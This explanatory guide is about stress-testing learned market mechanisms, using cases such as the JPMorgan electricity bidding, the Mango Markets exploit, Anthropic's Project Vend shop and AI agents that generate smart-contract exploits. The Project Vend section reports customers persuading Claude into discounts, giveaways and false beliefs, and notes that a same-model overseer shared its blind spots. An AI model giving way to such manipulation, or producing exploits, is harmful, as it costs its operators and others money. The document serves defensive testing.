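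CAISO's market monitors noticed the bidding in January 2011, about four months after it began, according to Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*. When the monitors asked about it, JPMorgan's staff said they wanted the plants to be picked and to respond to real-time prices. They did not mention the top-ups, although a presentation to executives that January had described the new strategy as capturing them.

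The two market operators asked for five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and FERC approved each one with an early start date so that nobody could use the loophole in the meantime. CAISO also recalculated past top-ups with a corrected formula, which was expected to recover 52 million dollars, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013). But JPMorgan began ten of the 12 strategies while FERC was already investigating. New loopholes also kept appearing after each ban in Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations.

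JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, of which $285 million was a penalty and $125 million was alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. One critic in the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million* said the sum felt like "the cost of doing business", while CAISO's head of market monitoring thought it substantial. On these figures, a firm that cared only about money would find the scheme worth trying if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 30% (125/410).

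Most of the individual bids were within the market's written rules. The 20-hour minimum running time was an exception, because the plant's real minimum was four hours. FERC holds that conduct can be manipulative without breaking a market rule, since no list of banned conduct could cover every scheme. Its case rested on intent and on payments for which the market got nothing.

A tester who searched only the day-ahead auction for false bids would have missed the Huntington Beach scheme, because the scheme's bids lost money at market prices. To find it, the tester would have had to run the bids through both markets and the top-up formula, then look at the final bill.

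### Mango Markets and whether the code is the contract

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform on which users could trade and borrow. A program valued each borrower's collateral at current market prices and lent against it. This rule was also automated but not learned. It relied on the market price being a reasonable estimate of what the collateral would sell for.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the token of the trading platform Mango Markets. He then borrowed about $110 million in cryptocurrency against contracts tied to that price, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

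An invented example shows why this is profitable. Ann opens two accounts, and the first buys a contract on 100 million tokens from the second at 4 cents each. She then buys enough tokens elsewhere to raise the price to 54 cents. The first account is now 50 million dollars ahead on paper, and the second is 50 million behind. The platform lends the first account 40 million dollars against this gain. Ann withdraws the money and abandons both accounts, and when the price falls back, the platform's other users bear the loss. Her costs are the money she put into the accounts and any loss on the tokens she bought. That loss may be small if few people trade them.

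This exploit combines two weaknesses from the tests for false identities, since the attacker trades with herself and can abandon an account that owes money. A tester could look for it by letting simulated borrowers trade in the market that sets the price, and comparing the cost of moving that price with the amount the platform would then lend.

The attack was obvious, because the money was gone and Eisenberg defended it as a "successful and legal trading strategy". Mango's operators paused the platform. Its token holders voted for a settlement that let him keep part of the money, but Mango later sued him for $47 million. Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* reports his lawyers' reply that the vote had already settled the matter.

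A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions in May 2025. According to *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025), the two commodities convictions were overturned because New York was the wrong place to hold the trial, which doesn't settle whether the defendant manipulated the market. The ruling is therefore much narrower than some cryptocurrency supporters believed when they took it as proof that "code is law", meaning that anything a program permits is allowed.

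Only the acquittal for wire fraud depended on how the platform worked. Fraud requires a false statement, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing a button labelled "borrow" included a promise to repay. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the platform had measured its value itself.

Prosecutors filed their appeal brief in December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level until they had repaid. They also say the program was no different from the software banks use to approve loans, since people controlled it and could change or pause it.

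The prosecutors have a good point about the word "borrow", but the judge's reasoning shows a gap in the terms of service that a designer can easily close. A sentence saying that users must repay what they borrow would have removed one of the main reasons for his ruling. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed.

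A second case also left the question unresolved. Prosecutors charged two brothers with exploiting the Ethereum blockchain to take about 25 million dollars in cryptocurrency in roughly 12 seconds. The jury could not reach a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Inner City Press, 2026). The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, then argued that due process requires the government to make rules for new technology through lawmaking. The FCC had dropped its penalty for coded bids because of a similar concern about fair warning.

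### Project Vend

Anthropic's office shop is the clearest public case of a trained model carrying out a market's rules. Claude set the prices and could change them after talking to a customer, although nobody had trained it specifically to run a shop. The setup assumed that a capable model told to avoid bankruptcy would insist on making a profit.

Customers got discounts simply by asking for them over the office messaging system. Claude handed out discount codes, cut prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if almost all the customers were Anthropic employees, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's sharpest loss came from buying a batch of metal cubes and selling them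 for less than it had paid.

Some of the losses were ordinary mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Nobody profited from that mistake, so it isn't an exploit, and a tester should count such mistakes separately from the discounts.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and changed the shop's tools and instructions. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before placing an order, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop also got an AI "chief executive" to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the chief executive approved roughly eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got some of that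 money.

The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many blind spots. This is a reason to doubt any safeguard in which one copy of a model checks another. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the procedures and research tools than to the chief executive. But it changed many things at once, and the staff who were the shop's customers had also begun to tire of haggling, which may explain part of the higher profit.

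The attacks that still worked were more inventive. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive, and Claude believed it. After a further suggestion, Claude announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Online polls are similarly vulnerable to false votes from fake accounts. Other staff tried to buy gold bars below their market value. Another employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both AI agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

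Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters attack the shop, and they also found ways to get things for free. These customers were testing the shop or playing with it, and the stakes were small. The case shows that persuasion works outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much a shop with ordinary customers would lose.

### What it costs to have an AI agent look for flaws

The attackers at JPMorgan were skilled people whose time was expensive. AI agents can now do some of this work. The best measurements of this come from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain under rules that are automated but not learned.

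In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025), Gervais and Zhou gave language models tools for reading contracts and testing attacks on a copy of the blockchain. The system produced a working attack for 17 of 27 contracts that real attackers had already exploited, and each attempt cost between 1 cent and $3.59.

Known attacks are an easier test if the model can recall them from its training data. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) therefore reports separate results for contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. Ten models together broke 207 of 405 contracts exploited since 2020 (51%) and 19 of the 34 attacked after the training data ended (56%), so memory does not explain most of the success.

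Anthropic also ran agents in simulation on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so an attacker would have made about $109 in profit per flaw. This profit is small, but the search already covered its cost with 2025 models.

The cost of producing a successful attack has probably fallen since. Across four generations of Claude, the amount of text a model had to process to produce one dropped by about 70%. In *EVMbench* (2026), a test from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, GPT-5 completed about a third of the attack tasks, while a model released about six months later completed around 70%.

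At Anthropic's rate of two flaws in 2,849 contracts, a search costing $1.22 per contract breaks even when the average flaw is worth $1,738. If the cost fell tenfold, flaws worth $174 would be enough, and many contracts now too small to interest an attacker would become targets. Gervais and Zhou point out that if a defender who reports a flaw receives a tenth of the money at risk, the defender needs flaws ten times as valuable as an attacker does to break even. When one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, they estimate that an attacker breaks even at about $6,000 and a defender at about $60,000.

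These prices don't carry over directly to a learned auction. Anyone can copy a public contract and attack the copy thousands of times for free. An advertiser on the shopping site can't see the network's weights or its rivals' bids, so it has to experiment with live bids and pay for its mistakes, as JPMorgan did. But a flaw in a contract usually pays once, while a profitable false bid pays every day until somebody notices. The false bid in the earlier example, which earned $100 a day, would take 18 days to repay a $1,738 search.

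It is therefore less safe to assume, as Zhang and colleagues did for JTransNet, that advertisers won't bother to find the best false bid. A single company could also do the search once and sell the result to many advertisers.

### Why there are so few cases involving learned auctions

There appears to be no well-documented public case of anyone making money by submitting a false bid to a trained auction network. That could be because few such networks are in use, because nobody has disclosed the attacks, or because the networks are hard to exploit.

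Trained networks are rarely deployed as mechanisms, which explains much of the lack of reported exploits against them. Re-estimated reserve prices are far more common, and bidders have had years to learn how to influence them, so the lack of reported cases is harder to explain by a lack of opportunity.

Secrecy probably explains much of the rest. The cases in this section became public for reasons that don't apply to most advertising auctions. CAISO has monitors who can see every bid and refer suspicious ones to a regulator that publishes its findings. Anyone can read a blockchain, and Anthropic set out to publish what went wrong. An advertising platform has no similar duty to explain a fall in revenue, and an advertiser who reveals a profitable trick loses it.

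The platform might not know either. An advertiser might be able to gain as much as JTransNet's reported regret allows, about 8% of the average payment, just by bidding a little differently from before. Advertisers do that all the time for ordinary reasons, so a monitor would have no conspicuous 999-dollar bid to notice.

The evidence that learned auctions are robust in practice is weak, given the gains attackers made in simulations by You et al. and Nedelec et al. Those attackers had advantages that real bidders lack, such as knowing rivals' bids or being able to retrain the seller's network hundreds of times, so real gains are likely to be smaller. But if attacks on learned auctions were happening today, most would probably stay out of public view, so the absence of public reports is a poor reason to trust any particular auction.

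The public cases also give a skewed picture of which attacks are common. Small false bids could be common too, but they are the exploits an outsider is least likely to hear about. In the public cases, JPMorgan combined two markets with a payment formula, Eisenberg moved a price that the lending program relied on, and Anthropic's staff talked to the shopkeeper. All three used something the designer had not modelled, and none would have shown up as regret in a single auction. A tester should therefore put as much effort into looking for attacks outside the designer's model as into searching for false bids.

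## Deciding whether to release a mechanism and what to do when a test fails

A thorough search will usually find some profitable false bids, so a tester has to decide how much gain is acceptable, and there is no agreed limit. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023), which trains networks to sell information to competing buyers, leaves open how close to strategyproof a mechanism needs to be in practice. When Guo and colleagues trained their version of RegretNet, they tolerated a regret of at most 0.0001. Whether that is strict depends on what one unit is worth and how many auctions the mechanism runs.

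### Turning regret into money

Suppose the shopping site's network scales bids so that 1 stands for 2 dollars. A regret of 0.0001 is then 0.02 cents per visitor, or 2 dollars a day with 10,000 visitors. On a platform with a million auctions a day, the same regret would be 200 dollars a day.

The attacker also has costs. Let $g$ be the gain from the best false bid in one auction, in dollars, and let $k$ be the cost of placing it, including the risk that the site closes the account. If finding the flaw costs $C$, there are $n$ auctions a day, and the flaw lasts $T$ days, the attacker's expected profit is

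$$nT\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;g-k)\big]-C.$$

Suppose finding a flaw costs 1,740 dollars, roughly the break-even figure for smart contracts, and placing a false bid costs nothing. If the flaw lasts 30 days, the site's attacker must gain an average of about 0.6 cents per visitor to break even, which is a regret of 0.003. If better AI agents cut the cost of the search tenfold, the attacker breaks even at a regret of 0.0003. The release limit should therefore be based on the cheapest search that an attacker could plausibly run during the mechanism's life, and it should allow for several attackers using the same flaw.

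Some harms don't appear in this sum. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* mentions Boston's old school assignment system, which some parents gamed by misreporting their preferences while others did not. No money was being bid, but Boston replaced the system with a strategyproof one for reasons of fairness.

### Why a low average can hide a profitable attack

Two flaws can have the same average gain of 0.1 cents when one gives the attacker 0.1 cents in every auction and the other gives a dollar in one auction out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. If each false bid costs a cent, the attacker can't profit from the first flaw. It can profit from the second by bidding truthfully until a favourable case appears, then lying. On the shopping site, it would make 9.90 dollars a day from ten false bids, which are also much harder to notice than the 10,000 it would make by lying in every auction.

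A flaw is more serious if the attacker can create the favourable case, for example by editing its advert's description or choosing which auctions to enter. If the attacker could do this for every visitor, it would earn 9,900 dollars a day from the second flaw. The tester's average regret would still be 0.1 cents, because it was calculated from the cases the designer expected.

A release limit should therefore cover both the average gain and the share of auctions with a large gain. The tester should also check whether an attacker could cause the worst cases or recognise them in time to exploit them.

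### What a sample says about auctions nobody tested

Suppose the tester draws 3,000 random sets of true values and finds no gain above 50 cents. If a share $p$ of all possible sets had a gain above 50 cents, the chance of drawing none of them would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so the 95% upper limit on the share is about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about $3/N$ when $N$ samples show no such gain.

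A share of 0.1% is ten auctions a day on the shopping site, but 1,000 a day in a market with a million daily auctions. An attacker who could recognise those 1,000 would gain at least 500 dollars a day. Lowering the limit to one auction a day in that market would take 3 million clean samples.

This calculation assumes that the search finds the gain whenever there is one. If it finds only half of the flawed cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The tester can estimate the detection rate by planting known flaws. She can also search for bad cases by letting the gradient search adjust the true values and the rivals' bids along with the false bid. This doesn't show what percentage of cases are flawed, but it can find flaws too rare to appear in a random sample.

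There is a similar limit for average regret. If $\hat R$ is the average over $N$ fresh samples and no bidder can gain more than $c$ in one auction, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most

$$\hat R+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}.$$

*Data Market Design through Deep Learning* works through an example with about 1.05 million samples and a measured regret of 0.001. The upper limit on regret is 0.0082 or 0.0154, depending on how much a buyer suffers when a rival is well informed. Most of either limit allows for rare, large gains that the sample may have missed.

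The allowance is larger for smaller tests. Dütting and colleagues used 10,000 samples for their auction with two bidders and two items. Each item is worth at most 1, so $c$ is 2 and the allowance is 0.024. Even with a measured regret of 0.001, the upper limit is about 6% of the average bidder's payment. A tester can often get a lower limit with the empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for how much the measured gains vary. If the gains had a standard deviation of 0.001, the limit would be about 0.003.

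Both formulas need the exact regret for each sampled case. A gradient search may find less than the exact regret, so *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* describes its regret figures as diagnostics, not certified limits. The search's error can matter far more than the sampling error. One version of RegretFormer had a regret of 0.00004 in its original test and would have passed a release limit of 0.001, but You et al. found false bids against it that gained 0.018 on average.

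### An estimate with a proved error

For some hand-designed auctions, Balcan and colleagues prove how far an estimate from samples can be from the truth. They try every pair of true value and false bid on a grid, average each gain over $N$ samples of the rivals' values, and take the largest. With probability $1-\delta$, sampling makes this too low by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

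where $n$ is now the number of bidders and $d$ measures how complicated a bidder's utility can be. In a first-price auction of one item, $d$ is 2. With three bidders, values between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.15 for 10,000 samples and 0.018 for a million. Halving it takes roughly four times as many samples.

The grid adds a further error, because the best lie may fall between two grid points. Balcan and colleagues prove that this error also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ if the grid gets finer at the same rate. Their proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and don't bunch together. Real bids often bunch, for instance at round numbers, and a bid just above such a number could beat many rivals at once. Bundles are a bigger obstacle, because in a first-price auction of bundles with three bidders, each extra item multiplies part of the error bound by at least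 16.

The method is still a good model for a release test because it takes the worst case over the bidder's own possible values. But it averages over the rivals' values, so the estimate can understate what an attacker earns by waiting until those values are favourable.

### Choosing a response to a failed test

The easiest response is usually to retrain the network with the profitable false bids added to its training data. This suits flaws that the original training missed. It won't help if the designer's model doesn't allow for the attack. For example, a network trained only on bidders with one account each won't learn to resist a bidder who uses two.

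Restricting the rule to a strategyproof form removes the false bids but lowers revenue. Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with the best auctions from two strategyproof families, in settings where two items could be worth more or less together than separately. The better family earned 3.7% less than RegretNet in one setting and 1.4% less in another. Choosing the wrong family in the second setting would have cost 12%. These gaps may overstate the lost revenue, because RegretNet's revenue is calculated as if nobody used any remaining false bids.

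Falling back on a simple auction is quick but costs more. With two bidders, two items and uniform values, separate Myerson auctions earn about 5% less than RegretNet. Suppose the shopping site takes in 5,000 dollars a day, so the fallback would cost it about 250 a day. The site should keep the learned auction if one advertiser's false bid takes 100 dollars a day from it, but switch if all three advertisers learn the trick and it loses 300. The fallback's reserve prices should be fixed or come from data the bidders can't influence. Otherwise, an attack on the retraining will also affect the fallback.

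The site can also release the mechanism and cap the possible loss. It could start with 1% of visitors, or limit how far any payment can differ from the simple auction's price. If the trial gets 100 visitors a day, attackers can earn at most 100 dollars a day from a flaw worth a dollar each time. A cap is most useful when the tester suspects there are flaws she hasn't found, because it limits the loss from those too. But a small trial may attract no attackers, so a month without attacks is weak evidence that the full version is safe.

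Delaying the launch makes sense when the tester can't put a limit on the loss, when other people would bear it, or when nobody could switch the mechanism off in time. Waiting costs the site the extra revenue the mechanism would have brought in, which is easy to estimate from the same figures.

### Why every repair needs a new attacker

After a mechanism is repaired, the tester should train a new attacker from scratch against it, with at least as much computing time as the original attacker had. The repaired mechanism has usually learned to resist the attacks the tester already knows about, so rerunning them doesn't show whether new attacks would work. The repair may have moved the flaw to a different bid, much as the model found another wording of a loophole when the simulated rule-writers banned the first. Even if a solver has verified the repair, that verification covers only false bids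 by one bidder.

The designer also needs new samples, because the limits above hold only if she chose the mechanism without looking at the test data. Suppose a bad repair has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team tries up to 20 bad repairs and releases the first that passes, it has a 64% chance of releasing one. The team can avoid this by keeping a final set of samples that nobody uses until the end. If the mechanism fails the final test and the team repairs it again, that set is no longer fresh.

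### A learned rule on a stock exchange

The Nasdaq stock exchange offers a real example of how limits and automatic fallbacks can work together. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let Nasdaq use a learned rule to set how long one type of order waits before it can trade. The wait, previously fixed at 10 milliseconds, protects patient investors from faster traders who act just before a price changes. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) describes a model, trained by reinforcement learning, that resets the wait for each stock every 30 seconds using 142 measures of recent trading.

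In normal conditions, the model can choose only waits between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, and can change the wait by at most 0.5 milliseconds at a time. If prices have been unusually unstable over the previous three seconds, the wait jumps to 12 milliseconds for three-quarters of a second. Nasdaq retrains the model every week outside trading hours and uses the new version only if it expects an improvement.

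Nasdaq reports a 31.7% improvement in simulation, but it got this figure by adding two different things, a 20.3% rise in the rate at which orders trade and an 11.4% fall in price moves after the trade. The simulation used trading from early 2022, so it is weak evidence about traders who try to manipulate the new rule. Traders might be able to do this because some of the 142 measures depend on their behavior. For example, the wait tends to lengthen when more participants place sell orders of this type. The narrow range of permitted waits limits what anyone could gain this way, and would do so even if the model behaved badly for some other reason.

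### Watching the mechanism after launch

An attack's profit grows with every day it goes unnoticed. To investigate one, the site has to be able to replay any past auction exactly, so it should log:

- every bid, with its time, account and payment details;
- the advert text and all other inputs to the model;
- the slots, the payments, and any random numbers behind them;
- the version of the network and prompt, and which bids went into its training;
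- every change of settings, with the name of whoever made it.

The site can then repeat the search for false bids each week, using real bids instead of simulated ones. It should also keep running the simple auction for a small random share of visitors. If the learned auction stops earning more than the simple one, something has changed, even if the cause is unknown.

Suspension needs both a fast trigger and a slow one. Suppose the site's daily revenue normally varies with a standard deviation of 3%. A trigger set at a 9% daily fall would go off by chance about once in two years, but it would rarely detect an attack that cost 2% of revenue. Averaging over 30 days reduces the standard deviation to about 0.55%, which makes a lasting 2% loss easy to detect.

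Some failures happen too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. South African central banker Fundi Tshazibana, in *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector*, warns that AI could compress a crisis of days or weeks into minutes or hours. Depositors withdrew an average of 4.2 billion dollars an hour from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and AI agents managing people's savings could withdraw money even faster. A mechanism that handles large sums should therefore switch to its fallback automatically. The tester also has to attack the trigger for this switch, because a bidder who does better under the fallback could set it off on purpose.

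There is little evidence on how well these measures catch exploits of learned mechanisms. California's electricity monitors took about four months to notice JPMorgan's bidding, even though they could see every bid. Small false bids in an advertising auction would be harder to spot.

### Paying outsiders to report flaws

A reward gives outsiders a reason to report a flaw instead of using it. Rewards work well for false bids, because the site can check a report by replaying the bid. A flaw that earns 100 dollars a day for 30 days is worth 3,000 dollars to an attacker. A reward of a tenth of that, 300 dollars, would not cover a search that cost 1,740 dollars. An honest researcher needs a reward above the cost of the search, and someone tempted to use the flaw may need nearly the full 3,000 dollars.

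The site should also give outsiders a copy of the auction to attack, with simulated rivals and play money, since few will pay for losing bids in a live auction to find out how it works. It should promise in writing not to sue people who follow the programme's rules. The copy also helps people who want to exploit the auction, which is a reason to open it before launch, while the site can still fix flaws without affecting users.

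The case for rewards rests mostly on calculations like this. There appears to be no public study of rewards for flaws in learned auctions. The nearest evidence comes from other systems, where outsiders found weaknesses that the designers had missed. For example, reporters talked Anthropic's shop into giving them things for free. If nobody reports a flaw for a month, the reward may just have been too small.

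### Should the law require these tests?

In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (August 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, argues that African governments should allow no automated market mechanism to operate at national or continental scale without a compulsory stress test and a named regulator who can withdraw it. He argues that AI agents find behaviour that designers never foresaw because they work without pause and explore every incentive. He also points to risks that no single firm's test would reveal, such as trading algorithms that learned from similar data and all react the same way in a crisis. In fast markets, responsibility can be shared so widely that nobody answers for the harm.

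Some financial law already works roughly like this. US exchanges must file rule changes with the SEC, so Nasdaq needed approval. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), Nasdaq amended its application to list the 142 measures, explain the retraining and say which later changes it would submit for approval. It also promised to publish regular data on the results. Because the model changes every week, the SEC in effect approved a procedure and a set of limits rather than a particular network.

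Most learned mechanisms fall outside such rules. EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their software and keep a way to cancel all their orders at once, but that requirement applies to participants in financial markets, not to an online shop's auction. The EU's AI Act will require testing of high-risk systems once its rules for them take effect. Its high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not advertising auctions.

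The most obvious objection to requiring approval is delay. Nasdaq's approval took more than eight months, for a change measured in thousandths of a second. A similar delay would be hard on a small firm, and would leave a known flaw open if repairs needed approval too. The United Nations University's *market can no longer govern itself* calls for independent audits, insurance, test environments and registers that show regulators which AI systems are in use. It maintains that such measures do not hinder innovation, but the Nasdaq case suggests that they can at least slow it down.

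It is harder to decide how much to keep secret. Nasdaq's list also shows how strongly each measure is linked to the model's choices, which helps the public but also helps a trader who wants to influence the wait. A regulator could receive the full test results in confidence and publish only the limits, the size of the test and the outcome. That would protect the mechanism, but outsiders couldn't check the regulator's work.

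False assurance may be the most serious problem. If the law limited estimated regret without specifying how to search for exploits, firms would have a reason to search badly, and the auctions tested least thoroughly could have the lowest estimates. A useful requirement would set a minimum search effort, let an independent tester choose the attacks, and make test results expire when the mechanism changes beyond agreed limits.

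Compulsory tests are easiest to justify where people can't avoid the mechanism and the losses fall on people other than its operator, as with taxes and electricity. An advertising site bears much of the loss from its own mechanism's flaws, so it already has a reason to test. The power to withdraw a mechanism is easier to justify than compulsory testing because it also works against flaws that the tests missed.

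### One-page checklist

**Before testing**

1. Write down the designer's model, with a date, and list the attacks outside it.
2. Set limits in money for the attacker's profit, the seller's loss and the harm to others, before seeing any results.
3. Name the person who can stop the launch, and the person who can switch the mechanism off afterwards.

**Testing**

4. Search for false bids with several methods and step sizes, and plant known flaws to check the search.
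5. Prove a limit on regret where the network is small enough.
6. Test retraining, extra accounts, colluding groups, attacks over many rounds, and any text that reaches a language model.
7. Report the average gain, the worst gain, and the share of cases above the limit, with 95% upper limits.
8. Multiply by the number of auctions, and assume that attackers can wait for good cases and search cheaply.

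**After a failure**

9. Compare the cost of retraining, restricting the rule, using a simple auction, capping losses and waiting.
10. Test every repair with a newly trained attacker and fresh samples, then rerun all the old attacks.

**Launch and afterwards**

11. Start small, with fixed limits outside the model and a fallback that the team has tried out.
12. Log enough to replay any auction, and keep a random share of visitors on the simple auction.
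13. Set fast and slow triggers for suspension, and test whether a bidder could profit by setting them off.
14. Offer outsiders a test copy, legal protection and a reward that covers the cost of searching.
15. Test again after any change to the network, prompt, data, bidders or rules.
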